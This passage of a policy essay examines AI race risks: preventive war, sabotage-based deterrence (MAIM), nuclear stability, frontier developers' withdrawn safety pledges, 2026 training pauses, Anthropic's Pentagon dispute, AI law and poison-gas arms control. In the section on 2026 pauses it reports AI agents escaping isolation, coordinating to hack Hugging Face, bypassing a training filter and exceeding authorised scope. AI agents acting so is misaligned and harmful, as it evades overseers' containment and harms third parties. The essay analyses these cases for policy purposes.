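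Spying does not remove the problem. If China can steal the results, the United States gains no lasting lead from racing. If China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack. Tight security might also require putting the whole project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

The first of the three rejections is too quick. A state may race because it expects its rival to be slow to recognize what is at stake, and on the evidence so far the Chinese government does not seem to be racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States could race for a while without much danger of an attack, though openly declaring a race would very likely alert China to the stakes.

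Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to race only if the other does, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that some models of the AI race describe. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will do the same.

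The threshold is that low because winning alone is valued at only 2. If the value were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint to hold back, and above 10 it would race regardless. So the disagreement with supporters of racing is largely about how good victory would be, and the fourth and fifth steps are meant to show that it would not be good. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. A government will build superintelligence if it sees a 10% chance of losing control by building it and a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome by leaving it to China.

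### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that superintelligence would be decisive, because they think the uncertainty is dangerous enough. Of their three risks, being overtaken is the simplest, since only one state can win and it may not be the one that started the race. They doubt Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would build a healthy lead, use part of it for alignment and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan seems to assume that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that China could then be pressed into the regime or disarmed without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that an American government would care about safety once it was winning.

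Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would attack a rival over its AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to picture China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. Yet in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

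A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. It would raise the stakes of the already dangerous dispute over Taiwan, because of the island's chip factories. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state falling behind might let computers launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as the "dead hand", during the Cold War. Several governments have since pledged that people will make launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that every nuclear power would keep such a pledge.

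Fear of losing to a rival also raises the third risk, loss of control. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warns that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Such officials would have close to the highest level of enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. A leader who considers superintelligence science fiction is unlikely to start a war over it, but is also unlikely to take precautions against losing control of it.

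### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

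AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the reasoning. A state that tries to build superintelligence may come to dominate its rivals, or may lose control of the AI and endanger them. Rivals would want to prevent both, so they would threaten to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. If the threat is believable, no state makes the attempt. To keep this arrangement stable, states would need clear rules about escalation, some openness about their AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

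MAIM would ease the commitment problem in theory. In the calculation above, a declining state must choose between a destructive war and permanent weakness. Sabotage would give it a third option if it reliably stopped the rival's rise with only small losses to the declining state. The rival, knowing this, would then have little reason to begin that rise.

A state trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence will find it hard to decide when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a bid for superintelligence may look like work on the next commercial model until late in development. If the state sets a low threshold for acting, it will threaten ordinary companies, but if the threshold is too high, it may act too late. Rivals could also disagree about where the threshold is, and one could cross it without meaning to.

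AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes a related problem. Mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation for an attack that has already happened, whereas MAIM mainly requires a state to judge what a rival's project will become and strike first. Katzke and Futerman think satellites would easily spot data centres on the necessary scale. But seeing a building does not reveal what its computers are doing. Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the RAND collection, doubts that outward signs alone can show whether computing power is serving civilian or military purposes. Better algorithms could also make the buildings a less reliable sign of a rival's progress, if they let developers build superintelligence with fewer chips.

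Sabotage might also start the war it was meant to prevent. Untraceable cyberattacks are safer for the attacker and hard to deter by threatening retaliation, so states might use them too freely. Victims might also blame the wrong country. A missile strike on a data centre would be obvious, and it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. Sabotage mild enough to avoid a war may not stop a well-funded project for long.

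States would probably also protect themselves. Mueller lists ways to discourage preventive attacks, such as hardening, duplicating or hiding data centres, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals by sharing information or technology. Duplicating or hiding data centres makes sense for any one country, but it would undermine MAIM, which works only while projects stay visible and vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorses the idea, and the right stabilising measures could make those threats less dangerous. This is a good argument for agreeing on rules about escalation, but a weaker argument that deterrence will hold, because AI projects would still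 be hard to detect and stop.

The reply may also be wrong about China. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy it, believing that China would use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. A government with that strategy would want to spy on American laboratories rather than sabotage them, because sabotage would destroy what it hoped to steal.

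### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Much of the fear of preventive war rests on the idea that superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Fearon considers this unlikely in his paper for Kreps and colleagues. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

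A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37%. This calculation leaves out cyberattacks on the command system, which could disable many weapons at once. But Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, and he thinks a worried state could disconnect its systems from outside networks much more thoroughly.

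Defence would be at least as hard. An attacker could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the defending country before a war. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move them into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

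Even a small nuclear arsenal gives a country a lot of protection. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet the Americans can't safely invade it and have failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that a country made vastly richer by AI would still be unable to conquer a nuclear power. If so, the declining state in the calculation would lose much less by waiting, and the main reason for a preventive war would disappear.

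Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can set such limits, and compare the exercise to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if we assume superintelligence could do anything at all, we cannot discuss policy sensibly. Both points are fair, but Fearon's is more persuasive for the next few generations of AI, whose abilities will still resemble those we know, than for a system far beyond human understanding.

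Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, leaders may believe otherwise. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect, and a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that in a severe crisis each side's fear of the other striking first could become more dangerous. Steps that states take to protect their arsenals, such as new delivery systems, could also add risks.

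### Would faster development bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody can tell how far along anyone else is. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as products of uncertainty in the early nuclear age. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, much later than many AI researchers now do. If development were quicker and governments could see each other's test results and the size of each other's training runs, they would be less likely to miscalculate. AGI itself might then help by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

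Her argument addresses Fearon's first mechanism, private information, but clearer information can make a commitment problem worse. A state that might have waited while unsure whether it was losing has a reason to act once it knows. The Cuban missile crisis fits this pattern better than it fits her argument. Once the United States knew how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, it said so publicly, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for a weakness he could no longer hide.

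Kreps also assumes a moderate level of openness, which a race tends to destroy. She recognises that a government hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy. Brundage, writing in the same collection, sees speed as the danger, because companies and countries that hurry cut corners, and because international crises come faster than anyone can handle them. Faster development might be safer if it came with openness, but neither writer shows how a race could produce both speed and openness.

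### Would a lead be decisive?

A rival has little reason to fight over a lead that will not last. Spies might steal a model soon after it is finished. AI could also spread through economies gradually, as electricity did, so that countries that did not invent it could keep up. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained soldiers and thousands of small decisions before it is useful in war. Mueller expects advanced AI, once it appears, to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces.

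These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would let one country dominate the world. They apply less to the case that worries Katzke and Futerman, in which a lead grows because AI systems are doing the research. Nobody has observed such a case, so the dispute depends on a forecast about technology that historical evidence about war cannot settle.

### Does rivalry feed on itself?

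If these arguments are right, rivalry speeds up AI development, and faster development intensifies the rivalry. Part of this loop is visible in the American case against regulation and in the two countries' dispute over chips.

But the loop is weak so far. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States and China have not adopted the secrecy and strict controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has loosened its export limits to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". None of the evidence shows that AI has yet brought either government closer to using force.

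The present calm offers only limited reassurance, because a commitment problem becomes acute late in a race, when one side seems about to gain a permanent lead. Until then, a worried government can still hope to catch up. The yearly risk of war may therefore stay near its historical level for some time, then rise steeply as advanced AI approaches. This added risk depends on how far and how fast AI has progressed, so delaying advanced AI would delay the risk too.

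## Whether leading developers will stay cautious for twenty years

A race between hostile states would push developers to hurry, but the fourth premise, that the leading developers may stop being careful, could be true without one. The evidence covers only a few years and is mixed. Since the start of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each withdrawn or loosened a promise. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training, and Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon and lost its government business as a result.

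### How outsiders can observe caution

A written safety policy is the easiest evidence of caution to find, but a company gives up little by having one until it gets in the way of a product. A company provides stronger evidence when it holds back something it could have sold, explains why, and lets an outsider check the explanation.

Even a delay can be hard to interpret. A company may describe a delay as a safety measure when it is short of computers or its new model has disappointed testers. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Nobody outside Meta can tell how long the model would have taken without the safety concerns. The public record may also understate caution, since the public doesn't hear about dangerous experiments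 that companies quietly cancel.

Some companies now publish more of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a great deal, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in the company.

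### What keeps developers cautious

The earliest reason for developers' caution was their founders' beliefs. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety. Such beliefs protect the public only while the people who hold them are in charge. All three are young enough to be working in 2046, but few chief executives stay in the job that long.

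New owners can affect a developer's caution as much as new leaders can. Time magazine reported in 2024 that when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that the military would never use its technology. Google has since sold AI services to armed forces. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was approaching a stock-market listing, which would bring in shareholders who mostly want profits. Founders can keep control after a listing, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta through shares with extra votes, and a listed company must tell investors about serious risks. But a founder who stayed would face daily pressure from the share price.

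Staff have leverage because good researchers are scarce. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, is a more recent attempt to use this leverage. But staff don't always push towards caution. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of the employees were about to sell shares at a high price. Staff would also have less leverage if AI systems took over much of the research, because a company could then replace a researcher who resigned.

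Concern for their reputation encourages developers to stay cautious if customers prefer the more reliable product, as Miles Brundage expected they might. It has less effect when an important customer wants fewer restrictions, or when every supplier has had similar accidents.

A company with a comfortable lead has time to test, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it loses that time as a rival closes the gap. Of these supports for caution, only law does not depend on the company's own position, but legislators can repeal or postpone it.

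### The promises that companies withdrew

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, so it could have found a reason to keep competing.

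Five years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still described the promise and its cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gave it the right incentives. It gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026, it published a new set of principles without the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). The Charter was still on its website that June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound by the promise.

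Fear of concentrated power is another possible motive, besides competition. Around the same time, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. Someone who believes that might not want to help a single project finish first, even a careful one.

The wording of a mission statement is weak evidence of a developer's caution, and critics have made too much of another change at OpenAI, the removal of "safely" from its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) notes the removal, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2024, when the text was cut to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The 2018 Charter, which included the promise to step aside, states the mission in almost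 the same words as the 2024 version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company needs before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but the clause still lets the least careful developer influence which safeguards OpenAI requires.

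After the protests over Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague said the reason was a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should lead. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google reportedly on the condition that militaries not use its technology, so a company's position can change even if the founder stays.

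### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. If its models became too capable for those safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training", a phrase quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the pledge as covering release as well as development.

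The third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It argued that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that it was responding to stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

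The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals, and most apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
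- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower expense, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

No promise to delay applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The race models show the most danger in this case, and such a race is also likely with leads of a few months.

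The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. The defence is that a promise no company would keep under pressure gave little protection, and that a frank account of when Anthropic would stop is more useful to governments. Anthropic also added publication requirements, and a rule that its board and an independent trust must approve a risk report if the case for continuing depends largely on other developers being just as dangerous.

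Both sides have a point, but the pledge is still not evidence of lasting caution. Anthropic, the company most associated with safety, made an unconditional promise and withdrew it in under two and a half years, before the situation it feared had occurred. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years, and after eight years OpenAI left its step-aside promise out of its principles. No major war forced any of these changes, and all three companies' newer positions refer to what competitors do.

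### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI's first long pause came after AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that some 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

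*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later, limiting the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

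A second pause came in late September. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that it was triggered by an agent that got around a filter during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would stop nearly all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

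Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted hacking tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that AI systems were starting to help improve themselves across the industry. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it.

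Outsiders can see these delays, and they are better evidence than any policy document. Companies that cared only about speed would have found ways to keep training. But most of the pauses came after a system had escaped its limits, and they lasted weeks. This kind of caution works when the first accident is small. It offers less protection against loss of control, where the first serious accident might be impossible to correct. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case because, by that account, OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model.

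The pauses also hurt the companies less than they might have. OpenAI and Anthropic were in trouble in the same months, and neither fell behind an untroubled rival for long. Congress and regulators were paying attention too. No leading developer has faced the much harder test of pausing for a year while a competitor kept releasing models.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a government may ask of a developer even when it is far from a major war. Most of what follows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

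American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the company won one of the Pentagon's large AI contracts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor switch it off.

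In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

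Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress had created with foreign saboteurs in mind, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with it, including work unrelated to the armed forces.

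The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which uses to forbid. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that it had no interest in either of the two forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if the maker of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses of it. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company. But what counts as lawful can change. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are set out in a directive that the department can revise on its own, provided it notifies Congress within 30 days (Congressional Research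 Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company after labelling it a threat. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" and does not require hostile intent. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit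 Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

The appeals court's reasoning affects safety work more than the dispute over contract terms does. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company meant well, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear such restrictions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the main things careful developers do. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat that training as a reason to buy from another company.

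The dispute also shows how wartime pressure affects judges. In April, during the conflict with Iran, the same appeals court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military technology "during an active military conflict". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the order. In a war between great powers, a government could use the wartime controls described earlier and would probably find it easier to defend its actions in court.

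Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that a developer can accept a loss to keep a limit on how its model is used. It is weaker evidence that developers would stay cautious about losing control of AI, because the Pentagon wanted freedom to use an existing model, not faster training or less testing. Despite the limit, American forces went on using Claude in their bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, which cites the Washington Post. For a competitor deciding how many restrictions to keep, the clearest lesson was that Anthropic lost its federal customers and other companies kept theirs.

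Yet the government soon wanted Anthropic's next model. In April 2026 the company described Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, to senior officials and had talks at the White House that it called productive. Judge Lin cites reports that the National Security Agency began using Mythos. A developer with something nobody else can offer has some power to refuse government demands, but loses it when a less demanding rival catches up.

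Congress may limit how the government can punish a company that declines contract terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would forbid officials to label an American company a supply chain risk for that reason. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

### Were these companies ever cautious?

Some critics think the leading developers are not cautious even now. OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone, then raised billions of dollars to build it. These critics also argue that OpenAI did more than any government to start the present race when it released ChatGPT in 2022. They expect companies to keep their promises only until the promises become inconvenient, and they see a company's pauses as what any firm would do after an embarrassing accident.

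The record supports much of this, but not the claim that the companies behave just as careless ones would. Anthropic could have signed the Pentagon's clause, and OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning, but neither did. The fourth premise also requires only that today's leaders be more careful than those who may replace them, which is a much lower standard than being careful enough.

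If the critics are right, the fourth premise fails, but only because developers are already so careless that they could not become much less cautious over the next twenty years. There would then be no case for hurrying on the grounds that careful people are in charge now.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, reports in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) the argument that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones develop advanced AI first. Competition alone could have the same effect. Even if every company stayed as cautious as it is now, the leading group could become less careful because the careful companies fell behind.

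### Law in place of goodwill

A law can require caution regardless of who owns a company or what its founders believe. It also addresses Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pause pledge, since a rule that binds every competitor puts none at a disadvantage. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies judge whether developers have made their systems safe, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

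Some promises have already become law. The company policies of 2023 and 2024 served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. The laws differ in how much they demand:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.
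- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties of disclosure and reporting.
- The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

Illinois legislators took up a bill in 2025 that would add yearly audits by outsiders, which the California law lacks.

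The American laws mostly require a company to follow commitments that it chooses itself. In California a developer may weaken its published framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small. OpenAI earned revenue at a rate of more than $20 billion a year in 2025, so a $1 million penalty would have been less than half an hour's revenue. The European law is stronger because the Commission can keep a product off a large market. But it does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have helped in a dispute like the one with the Pentagon.

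Laws can also be weakened. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but not its rules for general-purpose models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, after Congress failed to pass a proposed ten-year ban on them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the closest thing to a national standard, but it is not a law and no court can enforce it. Trump, who called it "morally binding" according to NDTV Profit, signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The accord might still be useful, because auditors who find problems create a record that a later law could rely on. For now it depends on the companies' goodwill, as did the promises they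 withdrew.

### Twenty years is a long time

None of today's best-known developers existed twenty years ago. DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. The leaders of 2046 may be companies that don't exist yet, a state project, or one of the Chinese developers that are now close behind. Their founders may have no particular interest in safety, and they will have made none of the promises discussed here.

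Even if the leaders stay the same, small chances of a lapse add up as they do with war. Suppose that three developers are cautious now and that each has the same chance every year of giving up its caution for good, whatever the others do. The chances after twenty years are:

| Yearly chance of a lapse | A given developer is still cautious | All three are | At least one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 99% |
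| 3% | 54% | 16% | 91% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 74% |

Nobody knows the true rate. We cannot estimate it from the three withdrawn promises, because they were listed only because they failed, and a company that drops a promise may remain fairly careful. Developers also influence each other, so they are more likely to keep or lose their caution together than the table assumes. A lapse need not be permanent either. OpenAI weakened its requirements in 2025 but held back a model in 2026. Still, the column for all three developers matters most if the least careful one sets the pace, as Anthropic fears.

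Restraint has sometimes lasted longer than twenty years. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban was probably excessive, but it outlasted many changes of management in the drug industry. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies, although no treaty required it to.

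In most of these cases, regulators or strong public disapproval held companies back, and the companies' own intentions mattered little. The pressure to build was also weaker, since no cloning company ever had hundreds of billions of dollars committed to going faster. Grace is right that restraint is common, but her examples are better evidence for law and stigma than for voluntary promises. Without stronger law, it seems more likely than not that at least one of the leading developers of 2046 will be less careful than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are now. Others may stay cautious, but in a close race one careless leading developer may be enough to undermine safety.

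## Which international agreements on AI could survive a crisis

A national law cannot bind a careless developer abroad, so only an agreement between governments could cover every leading developer. A stable world order could make AI safer mainly by making such an agreement possible, because peace alone does not stop companies from racing each other. In peacetime, governments can agree on limits, admit each other's inspectors and accept a small disadvantage without fearing for their survival. If those limits held through a war or a severe crisis, developers would still have time to be careful.

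A crisis weakens each side's reasons for keeping an agreement. Suppose a state gains *g* if it breaks an agreement undetected, and loses *d* if its rival finds out in time and responds. If the chance of being found out is *p*, the state does better by keeping the agreement as long as *pd* > (1 − *p*)*g*, which simplifies to *p* > *g*/(*g* + *d*). When *g* and *d* are equal, the chance of discovery must be above 50%. If a crisis makes the gain three times as large as the loss, the chance must be above 75%, and discovery may also have become less likely because one side has expelled the inspectors. A state that expects its rival to break the agreement anyway has almost nothing to lose by going first, so only near-certain discovery would deter it.

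This leaves out honour, habit and public disgust, which sometimes restrain governments too. The history of arms control gives some idea of how much.

### Poison gas in two world wars

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, Germany, France, Russia and other states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such a shell in service. The American delegate Alfred Mahan refused to sign, partly because he saw no sense in banning a weapon that nobody had developed. Britain joined in 1907.

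On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine over the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile and that the French, who had fired tear gas, had used gas first. Britain released chlorine that September. By 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

The delegates at The Hague in 1899 defined the forbidden weapon by how an army would deliver it, and by 1915 that definition was out of date. An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs could fail in the same way if developers found they could make a system more capable by giving it more computing power after training. The Hague promise was also not backed by a threat of retaliation. In 1915 nobody could immediately retaliate in kind against a gas attack, so the German army could hope to gain from striking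 first.

Governments tried again in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It had no inspectors, and many states reserved the right to use the weapons in retaliation. Italy broke it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Yet Germany fought Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States for years, and although all four had large stocks of gas, they generally did not use it on the battlefield. The German government murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps. It also had a nerve agent, tabun, and its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had one too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on German cities, and they advised against it.

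Most explanations give more weight to the fear of retaliation than to the protocol. Gas was also poorly suited to fast-moving armies, and many leaders disliked it. The ban probably helped a little, because it made the use of gas a decision for heads of government and left officers with few plans for it.

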